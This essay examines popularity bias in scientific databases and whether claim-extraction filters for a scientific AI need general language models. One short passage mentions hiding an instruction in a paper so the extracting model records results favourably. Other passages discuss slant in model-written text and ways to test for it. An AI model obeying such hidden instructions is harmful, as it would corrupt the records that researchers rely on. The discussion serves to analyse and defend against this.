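Even if scientists reported every result, a database would reflect which experiments they chose to run. Suppose chemists try ingredient A 100 times and succeed 30 times, and try ingredient B 5 times and succeed twice. A database of successful recipes will contain 30 entries for A and 2 for B. A program that learns from it will probably recommend A, although A succeeded 30 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. Five attempts are too few to show that B is better, but because the database leaves out failed attempts, users can't tell from it that B is worth another try.

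### Popular ingredients

Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, tested whether chemists have good reason to favour certain ingredients. They studied metal oxide crystals that form around small organic molecules called amines. The Cambridge Structural Database, where publishers require chemists to deposit new crystal structures, contained 5,010 structures of this kind, made with 415 different amines. Seventy of the amines (17 per cent) appeared in 79 per cent of the structures, an average of 56 structures each, compared with 3 for each of the others.

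Some amines might be popular because they are cheaper, easier to buy or better at forming crystals. To test this, Jia and colleagues chose 55 amines, of which 27 were popular, 16 were unpopular and 12 were absent from the database. Major suppliers sold all of them, and prices did not differ significantly between the groups. A computer generated ten recipes for each amine, with random amounts and acidity, and students carried them out without knowing which amines were popular. The paper reports 548 of these experiments. At least one recipe produced a crystal good enough for X-ray analysis with 17 of the 27 popular amines (63 per cent) and 21 of the 28 others (75 per cent).

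With so few amines, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, and the popular amines might be somewhat better. But nothing in the results suggests an advantage large enough to explain 56 structures against 3.

The laboratory's own notebooks showed a similar habit. Over three years, three students had run 557 reactions to make vanadium borates, a related group of crystals. They ran almost all of them at pH 8, the value in an earlier published recipe. In the random experiments, higher pH improved the chances of success, but reactions succeeded over a wide pH range.

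Jia and colleagues then trained simple machine-learning models to predict which recipes would work. One training set contained 467 reactions that people had chosen, and the other contained 370 random ones with the same 37 amines. The test was 110 new random reactions with 11 other amines:

| | Trained on human choices | Trained on random reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
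| Accuracy | 69% | 79% |
| Share of successful reactions identified | 46% | 85% |
| Amines with a correctly predicted success, out of 7 that had any | 5 | 7 |

Only 41 of the 110 reactions succeeded, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right 63 per cent of the time. The model trained on human choices did little better. The two trained models disagreed about 23 reactions. The human-trained model predicted failure for all 23 and was wrong about 16 of them.

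The test favoured the random training set because the test reactions were also random. Jia and colleagues also had each model propose recipes that the other predicted would fail. Both models proposed recipes for two amines, and the human-trained model did slightly better, with 16 successes in 20 against 12 in 20. Only the randomly trained model proposed recipes for six other amines, and at least one worked for each amine. The human-trained model was therefore fairly reliable close to familiar recipes but rarely suggested anything else.

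A model trained on published papers would probably do worse, since papers mostly leave out the failures that the notebooks recorded. Two of the researchers, Joshua Schrier and Alex Norquist, make this point in a later commentary, *Rolling the dice again*. If nearly every reaction in the training data succeeded, a model can't learn to recognize the ones that would fail.

### Popular conditions

A much larger database doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, collected more than 10,000 published examples of Suzuki coupling, a reaction that uses palladium to join two molecules. A chemist planning such a reaction has to choose a solvent and a base, among other things. Beker and colleagues trained several neural networks to predict these choices from the two molecules. They compared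 the predictions with a rule that always named the most common choice in the literature:

| First guess | Most common choice | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Base (7 classes) | 76.8% | 80.6% |
| Solvent (6 classes) | 29.8% | 51.7% |
| Solvent (13 classes) | 29.7% | 43.3% |
| Base and solvent together | 25.1% | 39.6% |

Beker and colleagues conclude that the models did not significantly outperform guessing by popularity. That seems too harsh for solvents, where the best model's first guess was right 22 percentage points more often. The advantage shrank to 6 points when each method had three guesses among the six classes.

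However, these scores measure agreement with what chemists did, so a model could score perfectly by reproducing chemists' choices even if those choices were all bad. Beker and colleagues therefore ran another test with 316 pairs of published reactions. Both reactions in a pair joined the same two molecules under different conditions, and their yields (the amount of product as a share of the maximum possible) differed by more than 10 per cent. The test was to pick the conditions with the higher yield, which random guessing would get right half the time. The popularity rule was right in 43.7 per cent of pairs, and three previously published models were right in 35.4, 47.0 and 51.3 per cent.

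So the models had learned something about which conditions chemists use, but almost nothing about which ones work better. Such pairs may be unusual, because chemists have more reason to try other conditions when the standard ones work poorly. That might explain why the popularity rule did worse than chance. Newer models may have learned enough chemistry from other sources to do better, but the database itself seldom shows how a reaction would have gone under unreported conditions.

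### Recipes that break the pattern

Wenhao Sun helped to build one of the largest databases of recipes for solid materials, which programs had extracted from papers. *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights* (Sun and David, 2024) examines its contents. The 31,782 recipes covered only 4,855 combinations of elements, and 91.5 per cent were for oxides. Known compounds of two metals with sulphur span 532 combinations of elements, but the database had recipes for only 72 of those combinations.

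Even for well-covered materials, the recipes varied little. The superconductor YBCO contains yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen. Of the recipes for materials made from these elements, 80 per cent used barium carbonate as their source of barium, and the average reaction time was 54 hours. Sun and his collaborators made YBCO in 25 minutes using barium peroxide instead. Chemists have a reason to avoid the peroxide, since some of it turns into carbonate in air, which makes it harder to weigh out the right amount of barium. But a model trained on the recipes would be unlikely to suggest the peroxide, so a chemist who used the model might never consider the trade-off.

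Chemists often leave a reaction in the oven overnight or for 24 hours, so a model that correctly predicts the published reaction time may have learned their working hours. Sun and David acknowledge that models often beat simple rules. One program included the published starting materials among its first five suggestions 82 per cent of the time, but this figure also measures agreement with earlier chemists.

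Sun and David learned more from the unusual recipes. For example, chemists usually make a compound of strontium, iron, molybdenum and oxygen by heating three powders together, one for each metal. One recipe instead combines the strontium and iron first and adds the molybdenum later. Sun used the record's identifier to find the original paper, which explained that heating all three together produced an unwanted compound of strontium and molybdenum.

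Calculations showed why this compound was a problem. Three grains of powder can meet only at a point, so the powders probably react two at a time. The reaction between strontium and molybdenum releases 93 per cent of the energy driving the whole process, which leaves very little to turn the by-product into the target. Combining strontium and iron first releases only 25 per cent. Once Sun and David knew the pattern, they found about 20 recipes that followed it. Sun and his collaborators then used a robotic laboratory to make 35 materials from both the usual starting materials and ones chosen on this principle. The latter frequently gave better results.

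A model fitted to the whole database would give almost no weight to 20 recipes out of more than 30,000, and a cleaning program might delete them as errors. The database helped Sun find the odd recipe, but the reason for it was in a part of the paper that the extraction had skipped.

Sun and David doubted that any existing machine-learning system could have worked out the mechanism by itself. AI has improved greatly since 2024, so that may no longer be true, but a current model would still need thermodynamics from another source because the recipes don't contain it. Researchers still train models on these recipes. For *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials*, Prein, Pan and colleagues (2025) cleaned 33,343 extracted recipes, which left 9,255 unique reactions.

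### Well-studied genes

Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Most have tens to low hundreds of publications each, while a few have more than ten thousand, according to *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026).

Some of this imbalance has a biological basis. Eswaran and colleagues compared the 500 most-studied genes with a random sample of genes ranked below 10,000 by number of publications. The typical well-studied gene was nearly four times as active, averaged across tissues, and its protein had changed less during evolution. Active genes are easier to measure, and genes that evolution has preserved are easier to study in mice or flies. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) accurately predicted the number of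 publications on a gene from a small set of its physical, chemical and biological properties and what researchers knew about related genes in other species. But a gene that is easier to study isn't necessarily more important in disease.

Habit also seems to matter, because researchers drop little-known genes even after experiments have pointed to them. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) found that published reports of experiments measuring thousands of genes at once tend to leave out little-studied genes and favour familiar ones. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, argue that databases contribute to this. Researchers look up their results in reference databases to decide what to follow up, so they tend to pick genes with long entries over genes with the strongest molecular data, and their papers then add to those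 entries.

This affects the predictions that people make from knowledge graphs. Bonner, Kirik and colleagues (2021), in *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, studied Hetionet, a graph with about 2.2 million links between genes, diseases, drugs and other items. Their main model represents each item and each type of relation as a list of numbers, and scores a possible triple by

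score = −‖h + r − t‖

where *h*, *r* and *t* are the lists for the subject, relation and object. The score is highest when adding the relation to the subject gives a result close to the object. To find genes that might be involved in a disease, the model scores every gene and ranks them.

Bonner and colleagues tested diseases ranging from breast cancer, with 1,159 links, to Fuchs endothelial dystrophy, a rare eye disease, with 22. Genes with many links ranked high whatever the disease. Several other models showed the same tendency. Laboratories can use such rankings to decide where to spend money. In one project the paper describes, specialists chose 55 genes for experiments from the top 600 predicted for rheumatoid arthritis.

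Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2023), in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, measured how well one could predict links while ignoring biology altogether. They repeatedly took two links in a network and swapped their ends. Every gene and disease keeps its number of links in this process but loses its real partners. The share of shuffled networks in which a given gene and disease are linked shows how likely the link is from the counts alone. A good approximation is

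P ≈ uv / √((uv)² + (m − u − v + 1)²)

where *u* is the gene's number of links, *v* is the disease's, and *m* is the total number in the network. Take a network with 10,000 links and a disease with 50. A gene with 100 links would have a 45 per cent chance of being linked to the disease, and a gene with 2 links would have a 1 per cent chance, although nothing in the calculation depends on what either gene does.

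Zietz and colleagues hid 30 per cent of the links in 20 biomedical networks and predicted them from probabilities based on each node's number of links. In 14 networks, a hidden link scored higher than a random unlinked pair more than nine times out of ten. A sophisticated model that does equally well on such a test may have learned only which genes have many links. Link counts were much less accurate predictors when the training network came from the literature and the test network came from systematic experiments on the same kind of relationship. This suggests that a gene's number of links in the literature partly measures how often researchers have studied it.

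A protein's popularity among researchers can also create false findings about biology. Several studies had found that proteins involved in cancer have more interaction partners than other proteins. *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements* (2015) found a correlation above 0.5 between how often researchers had tested a protein for partners and how many partners it had on record. After correction for this bias, proteins associated with some cancers had an average or below-average number of partners.

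### Who repeated the claim

As with β amyloid, many papers can repeat a claim without adding much independent evidence. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) tested how much independence matters. They used 51,292 triples from a toxicology database, each stating that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a human gene. They compared these with results from LINCS L1000, a large programme in which robots measured the effects of thousands of drugs on gene activity. A claim counted as replicated if the measured effect went in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

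Only 41 per cent of the effects the robots measured were consistent across different cells, doses and durations, and Danchev and colleagues used these for their main tests. Claims from a single paper replicated 19 per cent more often than chance, or roughly 60 times in 100. For claims with very strong support, from about seven papers on average, the figure was 45.5 per cent, or roughly 73 times in 100. But 89 per cent of the claims had support from only one paper.

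Danchev and colleagues then examined 2,493 claims supported by several papers. Claims replicated less often if a few scientists had written most of the papers about them, and many papers from such a small group provided little more evidence than one. The odds ratio between the most and least centralised groups of authors was 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48), which would reduce a 70 per cent chance of replication to about 46 per cent. Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9 per cent of the time if they shared an author and 88.9 per cent of the time if they didn't.

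Claims backed by independent teams may replicate better because the effects are robust, not because the teams are independent. A drug effect that appears under many conditions is easier for outsiders to confirm, so it may attract more independent papers. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied in the robots' experiments, but this may not capture everything that makes a result easy to repeat. Their own data support the objection, as scientists seem to be fairly good at choosing which claims to pursue. The first papers on claims that later gained strong support already matched the robots' results 72 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for claims that stayed in one paper.

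The number of independent teams behind a claim is more useful to a reader than the number of papers. Danchev and colleagues could count teams because the database kept an identifier for each paper, which they used to find out who wrote it.

### What corrects the pattern

Rewording papers can't add a study of a neglected gene or reveal an unreported failed reaction. To address these gaps, people who build and use databases have to change what they record, how they test predictions, or which experiments they run.

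The easiest change is to compare every model with a popularity baseline, as Beker et al. and Zietz et al. both recommend. The baseline shows how much a model has learned beyond what people usually do, though it doesn't improve the data. It works best alongside a test that doesn't reward imitation, such as the pairs of reactions with different yields.

Recording failures helps more, because it supplies the number of attempts. In the example at the start of this section, a database with all 105 attempts would show both success rates and how uncertain B's rate was. Sun and David suggest that papers should briefly describe sensible attempts that didn't work. But records of failures only cover what people tried. The notebooks in Jia and colleagues' study recorded every failure, but the model trained on them still performed poorly because nearly all the reactions were run at one pH.

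Filling such gaps takes new experiments. Jia and colleagues recommend listing all the options, excluding any that are impossible, unsafe or too expensive, and choosing at random from the rest. Schrier and Norquist add that random choice is better than human judgement but isn't the best possible design. Robots make more systematic designs practical. Several members of Beker's team went on to work on *Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions for heteroaryl Suzuki-Miyaura coupling* (Angello, Rathore and colleagues, 2022), in which the results of each round of experiments guide the choice of the next. According to a headline in Chemistry World's *All Suzuki–Miyaura articles*, an algorithm and a robotic experimenter doubled the yields of such reactions. Franklin, Donaldson and Firth (2026), in *Extracting Mechanistic Information from an Open Data Set*, note that chemists increasingly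 publish data from large screening experiments, especially for popular reactions such as Suzuki-Miyaura coupling. Efforts to collect better data may therefore also start with the reactions that chemists already know best.

These methods suit chemistry and cell biology, where a failed experiment wastes some time and materials. Nobody could ethically give patients drugs chosen at random from a catalogue, so a database of clinical trials will keep reflecting what doctors and companies thought worth testing. The database could at least mark plausible comparisons between existing treatments that no trial has tested.

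## Does the filter need a model that understands persuasion?

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is a reason to keep detailed knowledge of people out of a scientific AI, and training the AI on structured claims is one way to try. Converting a whole scientific literature into such claims requires a program, which has to recognise persuasion in order to remove it. Recognising persuasion seems to require understanding context, what authors want and how readers respond. The systems that can do this are general models, which learn from broad human text. The scientific AI would then have little knowledge of people, but it would learn everything from the output of a system with extensive knowledge of them.

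This dependence argument is right about some filters and wrong about others.

### Filters that don't have to recognise persuasion

A filter can work by admitting only listed kinds of content. If a form has fields only for measurements, "groundbreaking" has no place in it, and nobody has to judge whether the word was hype. Adding a field for the relation or the conclusion lets persuasive wording such as "as effective as" back in.

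Correcting "as effective as" mostly takes knowledge of statistics. A program can reject the claim by checking the confidence interval, without knowing why the authors made it. It can also compare a trial's outcomes with its registration without considering anyone's motives, and small models already match outcomes fairly well.

Knowledge of readers matters more when a filter writes prose than when it fills a database. In the back pain experiment, many readers seem to have taken "no statistically significant difference" to mean that the drugs were equally good. A program has to predict that mistake to write a sentence that avoids it, whereas a database can store the difference of 1.31 points with its interval.

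Some cases remain hard even with a good form. The velsomine paper says the drug "may reduce dependence on sedatives", which the study never tested. An extractor could record this as a hypothesis or leave it out. To choose sensibly, it has to work out whether the sentence was meant to propose a study or advertise the drug. "Revolutionary" is also hard, because judging it requires knowledge of the field and the paper's date.

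### Which models can recognise it

Broad knowledge of human writing doesn't guarantee good judgement about neutrality. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan et al., 2024) tested whether three general models could classify sentences as biased or neutral under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. Editors had already corrected half of the sentences. Some prompts only mentioned neutrality, while others included the policy or ten examples of editors' decisions. Average accuracy was 58 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing, and no prompt was reliably better than the others. Newer models would probably do better, but people also find this difficult. Over three years, Wikipedia's editors rewrote the 39 facts in the article on clean coal technology 142 times.

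It is less clear whether a filter needs broad knowledge. In the tests by Yun and colleagues, seven biomedical models detected spin with an average accuracy of 0.63, about the same as open-weight general models (0.64) and below commercial general models (0.75). Developers often make biomedical models by giving a general model extra medical training, so the comparison suggests that this training adds little, but it can't show how a model without general knowledge would do. The models were also still influenced by spin despite being able to recognise it.

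The hype experiment by Batalo and colleagues is a better test. BERT, their best program, was trained on general text before it was fine-tuned. BiomedBERT, which was trained on biomedical text instead, classified only about two fewer test sentences correctly. So a model can learn to recognise a boast in a grant abstract without training on novels or internet forums. But biomedical writing contains plenty of boasts, so BiomedBERT had still learned from persuasive text. Hype is also easier to detect than other spin, and neither experiment tested whether a model trained only on scientific text could detect subtler kinds as well as the best general models do.

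In practice, projects depend on general models for the more basic task of reading the papers. Project Alexandria used Gemini and Qwen models just to turn paragraphs into records. Even a form with only numeric fields needs a program that can tell which number belongs to which group of patients.

Scientist AI may face the same problem. Bengio and colleagues don't want to build its Predictor, the part that estimates probabilities, from a pre-trained language model. But they still need an algorithm to sort its training data into factual observations and communication acts, and a general model is an obvious candidate. Using one would be less of a problem for them than for Kumar and Garrabrant, but their training data would still depend on what that model classifies as fact.

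### What the filtering model adds

*The Case for Scientist AI*, published by the system's developer, LawZero, lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, but treats a forecast that temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035 as a claim that somebody made. Both choices seem sensible. But researchers inferred the link between smoking and cancer from many studies, so the first statement, like the Earth's orbit, is an exception to the rule that only measurements, computations and proofs count as factual. If a general model does the sorting, it will decide which scientific conclusions get such exceptions.

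A filtering model can also delete correct claims that it can't recall. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a program that rewrites training examples so that they contain only claims a particular small model can recall. One example correctly stated how much of the universe's matter is dark matter. When the program tested the model on this, all ten answers were 27 per cent, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined, so the program removed the correct figure. The program was designed to do this, but a claim filter that used its own knowledge to check whether findings were plausible could remove correct findings by accident. New and surprising findings would be most at risk, because the model couldn't have learned them in training.

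A model can also miss persuasive language when it is familiar. Batalo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 often labelled hype as ordinary description. They suspect that promotional adjectives have become so common in scientific writing that the model treated them as ordinary.

People have blind spots too, but these vary from person to person. Suppose 100 people each rate how firmly one paper states its main claim, on a scale from 0 to 10, and each rater is typically one point too generous or too strict. If their errors are independent, the average of their ratings will typically be off by only 0.1 points (1/√100). If a single model with a one-point bias rates 100 papers, the average will be off by a full point, and rating more papers won't help. A constant bias wouldn't affect comparisons between papers, but a bias that varied with the subject would distort them.

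### Evidence of slant

The best evidence of slant in model-written records comes from politics, where researchers have compared Wikipedia, which volunteers write, with Grokipedia, which xAI's language model writes. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) used a classifier to estimate whether the author of each sentence in a politician's biography supported conservatives or liberals. A biography's lean is the average probability of "conservatives" minus the average probability of "liberals". Grokipedia's biographies leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89 per cent of 572 Republicans. The average shift to the right was 0.126 for Republicans and 0.001 for Democrats.

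That looks like favouritism towards one party, but voting records suggest something else. For politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos compared the shift with a score for how conservatively each one had voted, which runs from about −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative):

shift ≈ 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

Grokipedia moves a politician with a score of 0.6 right by about 0.20, and one with a score of −0.6 left by about 0.07. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3, so Democrats on either side of that point move in opposite directions and their shifts largely cancel out. Comparing only the two parties' averages would therefore have shown little change for Democrats.

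The classifier can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions. Koch and Posztos also don't know whether other models would write the same way. Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline, since *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites earlier research in which both encyclopedias mostly used left-leaning framing, though Grokipedia did so somewhat less.

Structured claims would probably remove some of this slant. Wikipedia reports that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion law in April 2019, and Grokipedia adds that he was "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The triple (Mike DeWine, signed, Heartbeat Bill) would be the same from either source. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that the two encyclopedias had largely similar networks of who did what to whom and differed mainly in evaluative language. But Grokipedia also selected pages unevenly, with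 more emphasis on controversial ones, and rewriting the pages as triples can't correct that.

Other models err towards the centre. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine language models rate and summarise political news, and both the ratings and the summaries tended towards the centre. A single model scored all the summaries, so its own bias towards centrist scores could explain some of the effect there. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that when people wrote essays, extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that were neutral on the question. In another of its experiments, models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when instructed to correct only the grammar.

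A filter that tends towards middle positions could do damage in science, where the evidence is sometimes one-sided. It might weaken "smoking causes lung cancer" to "smoking is associated with lung cancer", and a spin detector wouldn't flag the change because the new version looks cautious.

None of these studies tested the extraction of scientific claims, so we don't know how large any slant would be in that task. I expect it to be small for melting points and larger for subjects such as diet or gun control, where the choice of relation can imply a political position.

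### Using the general model once

One reply to the dependence argument is that the filter can run once, before anyone trains the scientific AI, and then be switched off. This partly answers Kumar and Garrabrant's worry, because the general model never interacts with the scientists who will use the AI and so can't adjust its output to what persuades them. Its output is a fixed set of records that people can search, correct or withdraw. However, model-written data may pass on traits that aren't visible in the text.

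The filter also has to read papers in their original form, so someone could hide an instruction in a paper telling the model to record the results favourably. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to resist such tricks, because its training data would record the instruction only as something that somebody wrote. But that protects only the Predictor, not the program that does the recording, which they acknowledge could still be attacked.

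Bias in the filter's output is hard to detect. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a kind of bias in which a model adds caveats to one side or examines its ideas more sceptically. Each choice is defensible on its own, and the bias is detectable only in aggregate. Suppose a filter wrongly weakens 2 per cent of claims from publicly funded trials and 4 per cent from industry trials. Someone who checked 100 records of each kind would expect to find two errors in one group and four in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, they would need to check about 1,100 records of each kind, which would take around 190 hours at five minutes a record. A large project could do this, but someone would first have to think of comparing publicly funded trials with industry ones.

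An easier test is to give the filter two copies of the same passage that differ only in the sponsor's name, and see whether the records differ. This finds only the biases that people think to test for, but nobody has to decide what the perfect record would be. That helps because people often disagree about whether rewriting has changed a claim. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed.

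Readers' approval of a rewrite is a poor substitute for checking what it changed. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite biased Wikipedia sentences, it removed 79 per cent of the words that human editors had removed, but it also made many other changes and added more than it deleted. Crowdworkers still tended to rate its versions as more neutral than the editors'. They also found them more fluent, which may have influenced their ratings of neutrality.

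### Comparing unlike models

Several models with different weaknesses could check one another. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 labelled 83 per cent of the sentences as biased when it was given no examples, although only half were. Mistral-Medium instead labelled too many as neutral. Sentences on which two such models disagree are worth checking by hand.

The benefit of a majority vote depends on how independent the models' errors are. Suppose three models each get 10 per cent of yes-or-no labels wrong. If their errors are independent, the vote will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If half of each model's errors are on the same records, because all three learned the same mistake, the vote will be wrong about 5.8 per cent of the time. Most of those errors will be unanimous, so looking for disagreement between the models won't reveal them.

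Different models seem likely to make the same errors on this task. All 22 models that Yun and colleagues tested were more susceptible to spin than clinicians, and Kennedy and colleagues found the pull towards the centre across the models they tested. A second general model may therefore help less than a different kind of check, such as a program that verifies every number against the source table.

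### Training a narrow classifier

Developers could also have a general model label examples, train a small classifier on the labels and use only the classifier on the full literature. James and colleagues built their overstatement detector in a similar way, but they trained a general model, so the detector still depended on one.

A truly narrow classifier can only output a label or a score, so it can't add a flattering phrase or invent a result, and developers can easily test it on thousands of sentences. But it will tend to learn any consistent mistake in its training labels. If a general model supplies those labels and labels "novel" as ordinary description, the classifier will tend to do the same. Batalo and colleagues avoided this by having people label the sentences, which is feasible for 550 sentences and one kind of hype. It seems sensible to use general models to propose labels and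 have people decide the cases where the models disagree.

A classifier also can't replace the whole filter. It can flag "as effective as", but something else has to find the hazard ratio and put it in the right field.

### Letting authors fill in the form

Authors could instead submit their findings as structured claims, which would remove the need for a filter. They know which species they tested and which they only mentioned. Language models often missed this distinction in Parkinson's project. She points out that biologists already follow shared standards for describing genomic data and methods. Authors could also help with unusual studies, which AI tools tend to overlook because they rely on consistent patterns in language and data.

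In Parkinson's version, though, a language model writes the first draft and the authors correct it. They have more reason to fix errors that make their work look worse than errors that make it look better. Suppose 10 per cent of the drafts understate the finding and 10 per cent overstate it. If authors correct nine in ten of the understatements but only three in ten of the overstatements, 1 per cent of the final records will understate the finding and 7 per cent will overstate it. The corrections remove more than half of the errors, but seven in eight of those that remain are in the authors' favour. These rates are invented, but any imbalance of this kind would have a similar effect.

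Mandatory fields would limit the problem, since a confidence interval is harder to exaggerate than a conclusion. Journals could also publish the machine's draft beside the authors' version, so readers could see what the authors changed and whether it made the claims stronger or weaker. Neither measure would stop authors from choosing which findings to submit.

Author-submitted claims would not necessarily be free of a general model's influence either, because many scientists now write with one. Parkinson used GPT-5.5 to help condense the article containing her proposal. Somebody else will also have to fill in the form for the millions of papers already in print, since many of their authors have retired or died.

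## What useful information was in the wording?

Most of a paper's sentences never reach the database, whether a program or the authors fill in the form. Some of those sentences would have helped a reader see how sure the authors were, how far the result extends and why they ran the experiment. Several research teams have also tried to predict from a paper's wording whether its result will hold up.

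### Hedges and limits

Suppose an early paper on velsomine reports that "in mice, velsomine may shorten the time it takes to fall asleep". Removing "may" or "in mice" changes what would make the sentence false:

| Sentence | If the drug works in mice but not in people | If it works in neither |
|---|---|---|
| In mice, velsomine may shorten the time it takes to fall asleep | true | true when written |
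| In mice, velsomine shortens the time it takes to fall asleep | true | false |
| Velsomine shortens the time it takes to fall asleep | false as a claim about people | false |

With "may", the sentence is a claim about the evidence, correct if the evidence at the time left the possibility open, but without it the sentence is a claim about the drug. If "in mice" is dropped, most readers will take the claim to apply to people. That can be dangerous when the finding is negative, because "caused no liver damage in mice" becomes "causes no liver damage".

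A program that labels claims only as true or false can miss such changes. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, proposes finding two texts that discuss the same finding, then measuring how their information differs. Wright developed this method for press releases and news, but it would also suit a claim filter. Someone could pair each record with its source sentence and check whether the record makes a stronger claim than the sentence, without knowing whether the drug works.

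The certainty of a single sentence is harder to measure. Thelwall follows the linguist Ken Hyland in separating how well the evidence supports a claim, how strongly the authors word it, and how widely other researchers accept it. A certainty score based on the wording measures only the second. Conventions also differ between fields. In most of the eight journals that Thelwall's language model rated, nearly every article contained hedges, so a yes-or-no entry for hedging would be almost useless. Hedges were less common in the mathematics and electronics journals, where words such as "clearly" and "prove" were more common. Claims were weakest on average in the humanities and social science journals, so a score of 6 out of 10 that is low for a mathematics paper might be high for a history paper.

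Hedging also varies with language and date. Thelwall cites one comparison in which linguists hedged more in German than in Chinese, and another in which hedging words became less common across 2,652 articles in *Science* between 1997 and 2021. Stavrova and colleagues describe a similar shift in biochemistry, with fewer expressions of doubt and more of certainty. A certainty field would therefore be most useful for comparing papers from the same discipline and period.

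### Predicting replication

Authors who privately doubt a result might write about it differently. Yang, Wu and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, tested whether a program could use such traces of doubt to predict whether a study would replicate, meaning that other researchers who repeated it would get the same result. According to Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020), the program first learned which words tend to appear together in two million scientific abstracts. The researchers then trained it on the prose of 96 psychology papers, 60 per cent of which had failed to replicate.

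On papers it hadn't seen, the program was right 65 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 71 to 85 per cent for experts who bet on replications in prediction markets. Always predicting failure would have been right about 60 per cent of the time on the training papers, so 65 per cent may be only a small improvement. Yang and colleagues found that the prose predicted replication better than the reported statistics did. They found no evidence that the program relied on persuasive words or on novelty words such as "remarkable", and couldn't say what it did rely on.

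Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, tested how much a paper's wording helps to predict whether a study will replicate, beyond the facts that a claim database could store anyway. They collected 299 attempts to replicate studies in psychology and behavioural economics, of which 42 per cent had succeeded. For each study they recorded metadata, including the topic, sample size, effect size, p value, and details of the authors and the replication project. They trained models on 80 per cent of the studies and tested them on the rest, averaging the results over 10,000 random splits.

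The scores below show how often a model ranked a study that replicated above one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the model received | Using the text of the study | Using only the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.696 | 0.675 |
| Text, as numerical representations | 0.703 | 0.646 |
| Metadata and all measures of the text | 0.725 | 0.666 |

The wording alone was about as informative as the metadata. Adding the wording to a model that already had the metadata helped it rank only about 3 more pairs in 100 correctly, and the combined model did better in 70 per cent of the splits. The abstract's wording added nothing, so a database built from abstracts would lose little of this information. The gain was larger in a different test, where the models learned from studies published before 2012 and predicted 63 later ones. Adding the study's text raised the score from 0.67 to 0.82,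 but that figure is uncertain because there were so few studies.

Studies that replicated contained more quantifying words ("each", "more"), more prepositions and more words expressing certainty ("all", "total"). Studies that failed to replicate contained more positive words ("strong", "important") and slightly more words from a group that includes "may", "might" and "expected". Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that authors write more confidently about results they trust. If so, a filter that removes every expression of confidence also removes a weak sign of reliability.

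I wouldn't rely on any particular word, though. Six word categories were individually significant at the usual threshold, but about 60 text features were tested, so roughly three would reach it by chance. Two of the six contain words such as "anxiety" and "weight", which could reflect a study's topic despite the controls for it.

Six of the articles contained both a study that replicated and one that didn't, which allows a comparison within each paper. The wording mostly differed in the expected direction, but the successful studies also had lower p values and larger effects. The authors may have written more confidently because their numbers were better, and a structured claim would keep those numbers.

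Differences between journals are another possible explanation. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, used a text model to estimate replicability across psychology. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, later found that 37 of the 388 entries used to train it were duplicates. After they removed the duplicates and adjusted the model, its accuracy was 70 per cent, slightly above the original 68. But its predictions correlated with features of style, such as the number of nouns. Style varies between journals, so the model may partly have learned where a paper was published. If so, a database could keep that information by storing the journal's name.

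More recent tests have given mixed results. SCORE, a US government-funded programme, sampled claims from 3,900 social science papers published between 2009 and 2018. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), two groups of human forecasters predicted replications with 76 and 78 per cent accuracy, while none of three automated systems was consistently effective. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the systems failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. But they had designed the systems to predict experts' judgements, and had few replication results to work with.

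A public contest that began in 2025 was more encouraging. Teams gave each claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers averaged the squared differences between these probabilities and the outcomes (1 for success, 0 for failure). Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25, and lower is better. None of 10 teams beat 0.25 in the first round. In the second, all 15 did with their best model, and 78 per cent of the claims they rated highest replicated, compared with 33 per cent of those they rated lowest. The third round moved to 41 claims about health behaviour, and only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. The Center for Open Science notes that fewer claims replicated in that round than in the earlier ones, which may have misled the teams. The teams also had metadata, so these scores don't show how much the wording helped.

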